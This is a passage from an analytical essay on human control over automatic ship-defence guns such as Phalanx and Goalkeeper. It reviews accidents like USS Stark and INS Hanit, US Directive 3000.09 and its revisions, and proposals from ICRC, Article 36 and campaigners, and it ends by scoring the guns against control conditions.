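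On 14 July 2006, in the first days of the war between Israel and Hezbollah, a C-802 anti-ship missile hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut and killed four sailors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), the ship was about ten miles from the coast and carried a Phalanx, 64 Barak anti-missile missiles, jammers and decoys. Hezbollah had fired two missiles, and the other hit a small merchant ship about 35 miles out.

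The reports agree that the ship's defences were not active, but disagree about who had decided this. A brigadier-general told the press the next day that the navy had not known of a missile threat in the area. Ynetnews' *Inquiry* reports that the navy had not activated the ship's automatic interception system because many Israeli aircraft were operating nearby. Naval sources added that they would have switched it on if they had known what weapons Hezbollah had. The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack* also attributes the decision to ignorance of the missiles, but specifies that officers had deactivated the Barak system. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* cites a report in the trade newspaper Defense News that an electronic warfare officer had put the active defences on standby without telling the captain.

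These versions differ on who made the decision. In one, the navy weighed the danger to its own aircraft against a threat it thought was absent. In another, a single officer decided without his captain's knowledge. Both could be partly true if the navy had left the setting to each ship. The claim that Phalanx was on standby along with the rest is also an inference, though a reasonable one.

It is unknown whether the gun would have stopped the missile. According to DefenceTalk's *Committee*, industry and defence sources said that any of the ship's "four rings of defense" could have defeated it if they had been on and working, but some of those sources had an interest in defending their products. Carlson, in *Attack on INS Hanit!*, concludes from photographs of the damage and a crew member's recollection that the missile exploded after hitting a loading crane. The delay on its fuze is inconsistent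 with internet accounts that it exploded against a safety railing.

The Israeli committee of inquiry concentrated on what the navy had believed. It found that past information could have led the navy to assume that the enemy might have coastal missiles, and that it would have been advisable to operate on that assumption. This criticism of intelligence and planning would apply equally to a ship whose weapons all needed a person to fire them.

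### Which of the four grounds failed

| Case | Setting of the gun | What it fired at | Casualties | Ground that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Standby | Nothing | 37 dead | Activation, supervision |
| El Paso | Not public | A drone, in the usual account | 1 dead, 1 injured | Environment |
| Jarrett | Automatic, in the usual account | Chaff, in the usual account | None | Target type, environment |
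| Yugiri | Not established | The aircraft towing the target | 2 ejected, neither seriously hurt | Target type, supervision |
| Hanit | Probably standby | Nothing | 4 dead | Activation |

Limits on target type failed in different ways in the two accidents. If the usual account is right, Jarrett's gun fired at chaff, which is harmless but still literally an anti-materiel target, with a friendly ship beyond it. Yugiri's gun hit an aircraft with two people in it. A rule limiting the guns to objects would have prevented neither shot, because things other than the intended missiles can also fit the motion profile used to select targets.

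The argument from the operating environment usually rests on the absence of civilians, and by that measure it held in all of these cases, because the gun hit no civilians. The people and ships in danger belonged to the gun's own side. Warships often sail and train close together, so a friendly bridge crew can be a few kilometres away even on open sea with no civilian traffic.

The public record does not show a supervisor breaking off any of the three engagements in time. People could have prevented harm earlier, when they decided where the other ships would be and when the gunners could open fire. The official finding of human error in the Yugiri case also makes it hard to treat a person's involvement as a safeguard in itself, because if the gunnery officer did order the shot, human approval contributed to the accident.

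The crews of the Stark and the Hanit had not activated their guns because they did not expect an attack. Critics of autonomous weapons worry about the opposite failure, in which crews leave a gun in automatic mode for too long. Keeping activation short is safe for the ship only if somebody correctly predicts when a missile will come.

### No failure rate

Three harmful firings between 1980 and 2006 reveal very little about the safety of a gun that 22 navies had bought, because no public record shows, even roughly, how many hours the guns spent in automatic mode. As an illustration, if an average of 500 Phalanxes were in service from 1980 to 1996 and each spent 10 hours a year in automatic mode, three harmful firings would be one for every 28,000 hours. If each spent 1,000 hours a year in that mode, the rate would be one for every 2.8 million hours.

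The count of three is also uncertain. It is unclear which mode the guns on El Paso and Yugiri were in, so those incidents may not count as automatic firings. These incidents became known because somebody died, an aircraft crashed or a famous battleship was involved, and a navy has little reason to publicise a burst that hit only water.

The Stark's survivors and bereaved families made the one serious attempt to get performance data released. They sued General Dynamics, which made Phalanx, and other contractors, claiming that the gun was defective and that the companies had concealed the defects. The US government intervened, arguing that a trial would expose military secrets. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one suit, *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation*, in 1991, and another court upheld the dismissal of a second, *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation*, in 1992.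 The judge in *Bareford*, Higginbotham (1992), accepted that the plaintiffs had substantial evidence from which a court "might find problems, or even wrongdoing" in the gun's production and testing. But they could not prove what Phalanx should have done that night without classified data about its design and performance.

So no court tried the claim that the gun was defective. Higginbotham lists the four causes that the navy's inquiry gave, all of which concern the crew: the commander failed to recognise the threat, the watch was badly manned, the weapons were not ready and nobody used the radar to warn the pilot off. These causes agree with Sharp's published findings, and a gun in standby could not have shot anything down, however well General Dynamics had built it. But the navy was judging its own weapon, and outsiders could not check the evidence about the gun itself.

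### The cost of leaving the gun off

Missiles killed 41 people on the Stark and the Hanit, whose guns did not fire, while Phalanx killed one person in the three firings. These totals do not show that crews should leave automatic mode on, because Phalanx might have missed the missiles that hit the two ships, and nobody knows how many friendly aircrews survived because a gun was in standby.

That danger was real in both places. The Naval Institute analysis of the Stark attack counts 330 Iraqi anti-ship missions in the previous nine months and notes that Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships daily. American crews treated those aircraft as more or less friendly. A gun left permanently in automatic mode could have fired on any of them that came toward the ship at the wrong speed and angle. Brindel gave this as his reason for avoiding that mode. Israel's navy gave a similar reason for the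 Hanit, where the aircraft at risk were Israeli.

People controlled the mode switch on both ships, and sailors died while the gun was in the setting that looked safer. Using automatic mode sparingly protects friendly aircraft but raises the chance that the gun will be off when a missile arrives. Outsiders cannot tell how sparingly a crew should use it without figures for false engagements and hours of use.

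## 2012 to 2015: the first policies, written with the guns in service

Governments and campaigners wrote the first policies on autonomous weapons without those figures. In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, and Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban. By then, anyone drafting a rule knew that it might forbid weapons many navies already owned.

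Drafters who derived a rule from a principle should be able to give a reason for it that also applies to other weapons, and it should be possible for the guns to fail to meet the rule. A rule written to permit the guns is more likely to list their features without explaining why those features matter.

### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC later did. Its definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under US policy. In manual mode it is "semi-autonomous", because a person decides which targets to engage.

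The directive's general standard is that designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". In practice it sorts weapons into two approval routes. Most autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials must be satisfied, among other things, that operators can exercise judgement, that the design limits the consequences of failure and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Other weapons go through ordinary procurement without this senior review.

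The exemption that fits the ship guns covers "human-supervised" autonomous weapons. These may "select and engage targets, with the exception of selecting humans as targets", if used for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". They must also be defending an installation with people in it, or be on board the crewed platform they defend, such as a ship. A time-critical attack leaves defenders very little time to respond, and a saturation attack sends more missiles than they can deal with one by one. The case for automatic firing is strongest in these situations because the guns react so quickly.

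The exemption removes only the senior review. The armed services must still test an exempt weapon in realistic conditions, train its operators, give them clear procedures for switching it on and off, and have lawyers review it.

The clause contains three of the four usual grounds for accepting the guns. The table compares the 2012 wording with its 2023 replacement.

| Ground | 2012 exemption | 2023 exemption |
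|---|---|---|
| Anti-materiel targets | Any target except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| Short activation | No limit on time in automatic mode | No limit on time in automatic mode |
| Supervised operation | Required | Required |
| Limited environment | Local defence of crewed platforms and occupied installations | The same, plus networked defence and the defence of deployed uncrewed craft |

Neither version requires that the gun be activated only for short periods. A separate rule requires weapons to complete each engagement within a time that matches the operator's intentions. This limits how long the gun can pursue a target, but a ship could keep Phalanx in automatic mode for a month and still qualify.

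The clause names no weapon and gives no reason for the exemption. The best clue to the reason is the requirement for people on board. That requirement would make sense if the drafters wanted to allow automatic firing only when hesitation could get people killed. They may also have wanted the supervisor close to the gun and exposed to the same danger. Either would be a principled reason that doesn't depend on the guns already being in service. The requirement can't be meant to protect bystanders, since a stray round is just as dangerous to a fishing boat whether or not the ship that fired it has a crew.

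The definition of supervision is stricter than the exemption's wording suggests. Operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned. Phalanx's first burst may end before an operator can react, so officials who applied the definition strictly might conclude that Phalanx does not qualify for the exemption, at least when friendly ships are near. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone has considered the question.

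The drafters considered the kinds of accident Phalanx had been involved in. Their list of possible causes of failure includes human error, which the Japanese inquiry blamed for the Yugiri shooting, and decoys, which in the usual account drew Jarrett's fire toward the Missouri. They dealt with these dangers through testing, training and design, and did not make the exemption depend on a weapon's accident record.

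The clause looks like a description, in general terms, of weapons already in service. The close match does not prove this, because a drafter who started from the need to save a crew under sudden attack could have chosen much the same wording. But such a drafter would have had less reason to leave that need unstated. The treatment of mines also suggests that the department was avoiding trouble with older weapons. Mines meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive excludes them, again without giving a reason. Perhaps the department thought that other rules already covered them.

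### The revisions of 2017, 2023 and 2026

The Department of Defense updated only titles and references in the 2012 directive in 2017, then issued a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on autonomous weapons, although the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 and now included a flowchart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, and gave this as one of its reasons for considering the policy inadequate.

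In 2023 the department widened the exemption for defensive weapons. The 2012 version covered a gun on a crewed ship defending that ship. The new version also covers "networked defense", in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the ship or base it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vessels and vehicles on operations. So the exemption no longer requires that anyone's life be at risk or that the supervisor be on the ship under attack. If either had been the reason for the original clause, the department dropped that reason when the technology changed, but it kept the requirements for supervision and for materiel targets.

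"Materiel targets" may only restate the old exclusion of humans more clearly. Either wording allows a gun to fire at a crewed aircraft. The 2023 version also requires officials to document their finding that a weapon qualifies for an exemption. Auditors can check this record, but the policy does not require anyone to publish it.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the memorandum orders another update to the directive on autonomy in weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives the deadline as 90 days, which would have been early September, but the 2023 version was apparently still in force in early December. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned that a rapid update could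 put American and allied forces at risk. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

### What the campaigners asked for

*Losing Humanity* classified weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. Under its definitions, which DiNapoli (2026) quotes in *The End of the Loop*, Phalanx in supervised automatic mode has a human on the loop. But its definition of a "fully autonomous" weapon also included robots under limited human supervision, so the guns' position depends on how much supervision is too little. A ban would cover Phalanx in automatic mode if a veto lasting a few seconds counts as "limited" supervision, but if that veto is enough, Phalanx is only a forerunner of the weapons to be banned. The definition came from a concern about people losing the decision to use force, and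 does not seem to have been written to exempt the guns.

Article 36 concentrated on the control that people should keep. Its 2013 paper was a response to British policy, and Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, summarise its three requirements:

- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
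- A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

Whether the guns meet these requirements depends on what counts as one attack. If a crew switches to automatic mode because it has detected a group of missiles, switching is a positive action and the crew knows roughly what the gun will fire at. Article 36 accepted that a single attack could include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need "specific timely consideration" by a person. A gun left in automatic mode all day might engage a missile in the morning and a helicopter in the evening, and it is hard to see how the crew could have properly considered both when it switched the mode on.

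Under Article 36's rule, therefore, the guns could pass or fail depending on how a crew used them. The rule made no exception for weapons already in service. It required human control over each attack, which explains why it matters that the guns are activated only for short periods. The American directive leaves out this ground for accepting them. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a later paper for the Geneva talks, observed that some states wanted to exclude existing systems from any consideration. Those states had tried to write into their working definitions that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist yet", which would make the guns acceptable by definition, however their crews used them.

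The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that favours strict limits, proposed a harder test in May 2014. It required full awareness of the target area, "sufficient time for deliberation on the nature of the target", and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Phalanx would almost certainly fail this test in automatic mode, and might fail it even in manual mode against the fastest missiles.

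### Control exercised before activation

In 2015, two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law, published a joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Dutch navy had by then used Goalkeeper for some 35 years. The report treats meaningful human control as essential in every deployment of an autonomous weapon. It also describes the human role in decisions made before deployment as crucial.

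This is a good description of how people control Goalkeeper. They make most of the important choices before the gun fires: where the ship sails, which aircraft may come near it and when the crew switches to automatic mode. The designers also chose in advance to have Goalkeeper use IFF to rule out friendly aircraft. The councils' emphasis is also consistent with the ICRC's later view that people must make the legal judgement when they activate the weapon.

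The principle applies beyond these guns, because the legal rules on attack already require commanders to plan ahead. But it makes the sailor at the panel less important. If the decisive control comes earlier, careful planning could in theory justify a gun with no supervisor, and a badly planned deployment would remain unjustified however well the gun was supervised. Much also depends on what "deployment" means, because a captain who switches to automatic mode after a missile warning knows far more about the likely targets than an admiral who sent the ship to sea a month before.

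A British minister's answer of November 2014 appears to place human control later, at the moment of firing. The minister named Phalanx as an exception in acquiring targets, but said that a human must authorise the release of weapons. British doctrine, however, described an automatic mode.

The two statements are compatible if "authorise" includes switching the gun to automatic. DiNapoli makes a similar point about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process includes turning the system on, but only on the loop if the process is just adjusting the speed. However, if activation counts as authorisation, a human authorises the release of any weapon that somebody has switched on, and the British assurance would exclude almost nothing. Requiring a person to approve each engagement would be a real restriction, but automatic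 mode would break it, and calling Phalanx an exception does not explain why it should be one.

### Existing weapons as the benchmark

Horowitz and Scharre were the most open about using existing weapons to set the standard. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 American directive, according to a biographical note in Scharre (2023), and Horowitz was the official who led the 2023 update. Their 2015 paper is the fullest published defence of the approach by someone who had led the drafting, though it came too late to be direct evidence of what the drafters thought in 2012.

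They start with an extreme case in which a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires it, but without meaningful control, because the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. They then look at how people control weapons in practice, from soldiers entering a building to pilots firing at aircraft they cannot see. One example is the supervised defensive systems that at least 30 countries own. They argue that people control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding to activate them, and watching so that they can turn them off if circumstances change.

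Horowitz and Scharre identify two features that these examples share. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the action is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre add a third condition, that designers and testers have made the weapon controllable and that its operators are properly trained.

Horowitz and Scharre treat control as meaningful "in one sense or another" in all of their examples, including the supervised defensive systems, and then look for a definition that fits them all. The resulting conditions are reasonable, and a badly trained crew could still break them. But the conditions come from a group of weapons that includes Phalanx, so the fact that Phalanx meets them proves little.

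The button example is also a bigger problem for the guns than Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge. In manual mode, a sailor who sees a recommendation to fire at a fast missile has time to do little more than press the button. If the sailor knows nothing else about the situation, this is uncomfortably close to the room with the light. Knowledge acquired earlier, such as a missile warning or a report that no friendly aircraft are nearby, gives the sailor better control, but a crew can have that knowledge in automatic mode too. The example therefore supports the Dutch councils' emphasis on earlier decisions and suggests that requiring a button press for each target may add very little.

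Horowitz and Scharre also state that such defensive systems have existed for decades "without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness". One of their own footnotes, on the fear that nobody would answer for an autonomous weapon's mistake, makes this harder to accept. It cites the American Patriot, a land-based air defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War and killed the pilots. Patriot is not a close-in gun, but it belongs to the same broad family of defensive systems, which their survey presents as uncontroversial.

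### The drafters' best defence

Horowitz and Scharre argue that a definition which rules out weapons in uncontroversial use is "not practical or likely to be adopted", especially if some of those weapons make civilian casualties less likely. This is partly a political point, since states will not sign a rule that disarms their own ships. The better argument behind it is that people may be more confident that a particular weapon is acceptable than that any new definition of "meaningful" is correct. If a definition rules out a weapon that navies have used lawfully for decades, the mistake is more likely to be in the definition.

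They apply this reasoning to ICRAC's proposal with some success. Nobody can call back a thrown stone, and people who used catapults did not have full awareness of where the stones would land. Archers would also have failed such a standard, so it cannot identify what is new about autonomous weapons. A short decision time does not prove a lack of control either, because a soldier entering a room may have only a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant.

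The argument is weaker for Phalanx. The archer and the soldier choose whom or what to shoot at, however quickly and on however little information. Phalanx was an old weapon by 2015, but in automatic mode it selects its own targets, which is the feature that led people to ask for a new standard. Grouping it with the bow and the catapult assumes that this difference doesn't matter, but the standard is supposed to decide whether it does.

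The defence of the guns also depends on how they came to be accepted. Decades of use are good evidence if people examined the guns' record and found it satisfactory. But the guns were uncontroversial partly because people lacked information about that record. American courts had dismissed the Stark families' claims without a trial, and no navy had published how often its guns fired by mistake.

The drafters were still right to be suspicious of any standard that the guns would fail, because a verdict against a weapon that fires mainly at missiles, usually far from civilians, would need a good explanation. The guns can therefore be used to check a standard that is justified on other grounds, such as Article 36's requirement of control over each attack. But if the standard was derived from the guns, the fact that they meet it does not count in their favour.

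## 2016 to 2021: the criteria spelled out and the two guns scored

The American directive calls for "appropriate" human judgement and Article 36 for "meaningful" control, but neither word helps a captain decide how long to leave Phalanx in automatic mode. Between 2016 and 2021, several researchers and the ICRC published conditions detailed enough to apply to a particular gun.

### Sharkey's five levels

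Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, proposed a scale of human control over weapons. Noel Sharkey is a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, and he based the scale on research into how people supervise automated machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, later used a slightly modified version:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
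2. A program suggests several targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks the target, and a person watching can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks the target, and nobody is involved after the planning and activation.

Their changes affect levels 4 and 5. In Sharkey's own version, the person at level 4 has only a restricted time to veto the attack, which describes Phalanx more closely.

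Phalanx is at level 3 in manual mode. In automatic mode it is at level 4 if a sailor is watching the panel and at level 5 if nobody is, although the gun works the same way in both cases. On the Stark, the technician who operated Phalanx left for the toilet 19 minutes before the first missile hit. If the gun had been in automatic mode instead of standby, the technician's absence alone would have moved it from level 4 to level 5.

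Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, calls level 3 unacceptable because it produces automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Phalanx fails this standard even in manual mode. It presumably fails in automatic mode too, since letting a person object to an attack is a weaker safeguard than requiring their approval.

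In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) cite Sharkey in discussing the strict ethical view that a person must reason about every use of force. They think this view would rule out autonomous weapons wherever the weapons endanger people or property, with a possible exception for purely military targets with nobody inside, such as missiles, rockets or drones. The exception makes sense if human reasoning is required out of respect for the person under attack, but less sense if it is required to catch mistakes, because the gun may have mistaken something else for a missile.

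### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Boulanin and colleagues' report for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) starts from three difficulties that any user of an autonomous weapon faces. First, the law requires value judgements that sensor readings cannot supply, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive. Second, circumstances can change between activation and firing. Third, the user cannot fully predict the weapon's effects.

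All three difficulties are smaller when the target is a missile over open sea. The crew has little civilian harm to weigh, the missile remains a military objective, and the gun's range is limited. The difficulties remain large when the target is a small boat near a harbour.

The report's general test has two parts. Users must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in the place where they use it, and they must exercise their own judgement and intent in each attack. Boulanin and colleagues group the practical measures into three kinds:

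- *Limits on the weapon* restrict its kinds of target, the area it covers, the time it stays active and the effects of its fire. They also include fail-safe mechanisms, such as one that switches the weapon off outside a set time or place.
- *Limits on the surroundings* keep civilians and the weapon apart, for example by using it only in empty areas or by declaring an exclusion zone for ships and aircraft.
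- *Human-machine interaction* covers a supervisor's ability to understand what the weapon is doing and to stop it.

Some experts at the workshop behind the report thought a sophisticated enough weapon would need little control from its user during an attack. Others thought the law requires human judgement however good the weapon becomes. Both groups accepted the same three kinds of measure as a minimum.

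Measures of one kind can make up for weakness in another. One of the report's examples is a ship defending itself against many missiles. Nobody can identify and select targets fast enough, so the navy has to compensate with stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. Boulanin and colleagues even allow that an anti-materiel weapon might need no supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if the other limits make the user certain enough that it will not endanger protected people or objects.

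On this account, a weak veto doesn't by itself make Phalanx unacceptable, but it makes the target profile and the surroundings matter more. Those were the weak points in several of the accidents. The towing aircraft that Yugiri shot down fitted the profile of a threat, and the Missouri and the Iwo Jima were within range of another ship's gun.

The report also describes what good supervision would require. It cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study military robots, for the number of people needed to operate unmanned vehicles safely:

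*people = vehicles + payloads + 1*

The payloads are the sensors or weapons on board, and the extra person is a safety officer. Counting a Phalanx mount as one vehicle with one payload gives three people. The comparison is loose because nobody has to steer a gun fixed to a deck, but leaving out the vehicle still gives two. The Stark had one Phalanx technician, who was also responsible for a fire-control radar.

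### A strict rule with an exception for defence

Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote for ICRAC, whose 2014 proposal would almost certainly have ruled out Phalanx in automatic mode, but they are more lenient towards the gun. They think a single standard for every weapon will be too strict for some and too loose for others, so they begin with what human control is supposed to achieve. A person must be able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, somebody must be answerable if the weapon's use breaks the law, and a moral agent, not a machine, must take decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

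They turn these aims into "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part gives the required level of human control on the five-level scale. The default is level 1 or 2, and level 5 is never acceptable. Weapons may operate with less human control than the default only under exceptions that states have agreed internationally for specific weapon types and uses.

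Phalanx is one of the proposal's examples for a level 4 exception, along with two land-based systems, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. The exception would cover weapons that defend places or vehicles with people in them. The proposal does not name Goalkeeper, but the reasoning should extend to it because it also defends crewed ships. States have not agreed to any such exception, so under a literal reading of the proposal, crews could not yet use automatic mode at all.

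Another of their rules requires a weapon that engages people, or targets with people inside, to operate at level 3 or above, even on the high seas with no civilians around, so that a person can check whether anybody in the target is wounded or surrendering. This rule conflicts with the exception for defending occupied vehicles when a fighter aircraft flies at a warship. Level 4 is enough for Phalanx to defend the ship, but the aircraft is also occupied, so attacking it requires level 3 or above. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say which rule takes priority. But they describe the defensive systems as acceptable when crews use them as intended, against incoming shells and missiles, so the exception probably doesn't extend to attacks on crewed aircraft.

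If so, a crew could not comply just by switching on automatic mode and watching, because Phalanx checks how an object moves but not whether anyone is inside it. The crew would have to return to manual mode whenever a crewed aircraft might approach on a threatening course.

Amoroso and Tamburrini relax another requirement for defensive guns. They consider a weapon incompatible with proper human control unless it explains what it is about to do and presents information that operators can understand. In a footnote, they suggest special treatment for systems that defend inhabited vehicles and buildings against sudden attacks, because some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow. One idea is to colour incoming objects on the display according to how closely they resemble known projectiles.

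The reason for special treatment is good, since people could die if the response were slower. But it explains why a crew would want automatic firing, not how the crew controls it, and a weapon could be both necessary and out of human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have a stronger case if they said that some loss of control is acceptable when the target is a missile and the ship would otherwise sink.

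They also repeat Horowitz and Scharre's objection to standards that would ban undisputed weapons, and add that exempting systems like Phalanx might reduce states' resistance to a treaty. Neither argument shows that a sailor at the panel has enough control.

### The ICRC's bans and limits

In May 2021 the ICRC (2021) moved from general concern to specific recommendations. It proposed two bans. One would cover autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the other would cover those designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons it proposed four kinds of limit:

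- on targets, for example by allowing only military objectives by nature
- on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
- on the situation, for example by allowing use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent
- on supervision, so that a person can intervene and switch the weapon off in time

These are close to the four usual grounds for accepting ship-defence guns. They also match the ICRC's account of current practice, which in this paper includes short periods of activation. The ICRC openly presents that practice as a source of examples for the limits it wants.

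The match makes passing the test weaker evidence in the guns' favour, but it still counts, because the ICRC gives a separate reason for each limit. For example, it wants activation to be short because a user's assumptions about the area go out of date. That reason applies as much to a new kind of drone as to a gun from 1980. The limits can also exclude weapons that were once in ordinary use. Boulanin and colleagues point out that armies tried to control anti-personnel mines with fences and warning signs, but these measures failed to protect civilians, and states then banned the mines.

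A limit justified mainly as "grounded in present practice" would also become harder to defend as practice changed. The ICRC (2026) has since warned that the constraints on where militaries use autonomous weapons, and against what, are loosening.

The ICRC's 2021 paper also suggests a useful comparison for judging the risk, between people using weapons against targets they choose and people using weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. Supporters of autonomous weapons often compare machines with people instead. Phalanx suits the ICRC's comparison unusually well because the same gun on the same ship can work either way. Switching it to automatic removes one check by one sailor, which helps little against a fast missile that the gun detects late but could matter a great deal when a slow aircraft happens to fit the target profile.

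The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) applies the same position to a draft text from the Geneva talks. The ICRC wanted states to keep the draft's characterization of autonomous weapons and its ban on using them where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. It also wanted to keep the requirements for human judgement and control, realistic testing and adequate reliability.

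The ICRC would add two rules. The first would ban weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second, which an earlier version of the draft included, would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Both rules would still allow Phalanx and Goalkeeper to be used against missiles. This is consistent with an advocacy paper in which the ICRC (2026) says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

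### The campaigners' verdict and the Dutch update

Stop Killer Robots, the campaign against autonomous weapons, reached a similar conclusion about Phalanx in February 2020. In its briefing paper *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2020) wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem "to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" and that a final treaty would be unlikely to restrict them. Docherty worked for Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, which had both treated close-in guns in 2012 as a sign of where weapons were heading.

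Her reasons are that these systems work within tight parameters in relatively controlled environments, target munitions and not people, and give a person an opportunity to override them. She doesn't mention how long crews leave them on, and her verdict concerns missiles and rockets, not the aircraft and boats that Phalanx can also engage.

The campaign's proposed treaty would still cover the guns, because it applies to every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor readings. States would have to assess each one. Docherty suggests that assessing existing systems could also help states define meaningful human control. That would repeat the problem with Horowitz and Scharre's definition, which they based partly on the guns they meant to judge with it.

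The same paper sets some conditions that are harder for the guns to meet. Docherty says that merely flipping a switch to turn on a weapon would not be enough, and she lists sufficient time for deliberation among the elements of control. A crew that switches to automatic mode on a routine patrol and then keeps watch, with only a few seconds' warning of an attack, has done little more than flip the switch. But she treats control as a combination of elements, so tight limits on the target could make up for the lack of time. Boulanin and colleagues treat the overloaded ship the same way.

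In December 2021 the two Dutch advisory councils updated their 2015 advice. They recommended banning fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that operate outside human control, and regulating partially autonomous ones. Goalkeeper's status under this division depends on a judgement about whether people control it.

### The scorecard

The scorecard below applies these conditions to the two guns. Most of the rows follow the ICRC's 2021 paper, which has separate rules on people and on objects as targets, and the accountability row comes from Amoroso and Tamburrini. The marks mean the following:

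- *Met by design*: the equipment secures the condition whatever the crew does.
- *Met only by procedure*: the crew has to secure it through orders, training or habit.
- *Not met*: the condition fails in the ordinary use of that mode.
- *Not publicly known*: public sources do not show how, or whether, the navy secures it.

The surface column assumes that Phalanx can select a boat and fire without approval, but it is not publicly clear whether it can. Its maker stresses that the infrared camera lets operators identify targets before engaging them. If a sailor always chooses the boat, the gun is not acting autonomously in this role and the limits on autonomous weapons do not apply.

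| Condition | Phalanx, automatic, against air targets | Phalanx against surface targets | Goalkeeper, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type: not people | **Met by design.** It looks for fast objects approaching the ship | **Met by design.** It tracks craft, though usually with people aboard | **Met by design.** It tracks missiles and aircraft |
| Target type: only military objectives by nature | **Met only by procedure.** It tests motion and has no IFF check | **Not met.** A small boat is often a lawful target only because of its use | **Met only by procedure.** IFF rules out friendly aircraft but not civilian ones |
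| Short duration | **Met only by procedure.** The crew sets the mode | **Not publicly known** | **Not publicly known** |
| Limited area, no civilians | **Met only by procedure.** Rounds can travel 5.5 km, so the ship's position matters | **Not met.** Small boats are mainly a threat near coasts and ports | **Met only by procedure.** The ship's position matters |
| Supervision and power to stop | **Met only by procedure.** Someone must be at the panel and act before the first burst | **Met only by procedure.** The operator has a camera and more time | **Met only by procedure.** The operator has a camera but only seconds |
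| Predictability and operator understanding | **Met only by procedure.** The rules are fixed, but the crew must know their gaps | **Not publicly known** | **Not publicly known** |
| Accountability | **Met only by procedure.** Navies have held officers responsible | **Met only by procedure.** The same chain of command applies | **Met only by procedure.** A chain of command applies, but no well-known case has tested it |

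The equipment by itself meets only one condition, that the guns do not pick out individual people. Some other features help but are not enough. Goalkeeper's IFF check removes one kind of mistake. Phalanx's magazine limits the scale of an attack to about fifteen bursts of 100 rounds before someone has to reload it. Both guns are also fixed to their ships, unlike a drone that searches a wide area.

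The ICRC's target rule is hard to apply to boats because their status depends on what people are doing with them. If an attacker loads explosives into an ordinary fishing boat, it becomes a military objective by its use, while another fishing boat of the same size, speed and heading remains civilian. The setting can make the rule even harder to apply. Attackers struck USS Cole, for example, while it was refuelling in the port of Aden.

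Supervision is much easier against a boat than against a fast missile, which may leave the operator less than a second for judgement. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers about 21 metres a second, so it takes 72 seconds to cross the gun's effective range of 1,490 metres. An operator with a camera could use that time to look at the boat, consult the captain and watch how the boat responds to a warning.

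Phalanx is best supervised when used against boats, the role in which it scores worst on target type. If supervision were the main reason people accept it, they should be more comfortable with its use against boats than against missiles. They usually are not, which suggests that they accept it mainly because of what it targets and where it is used.

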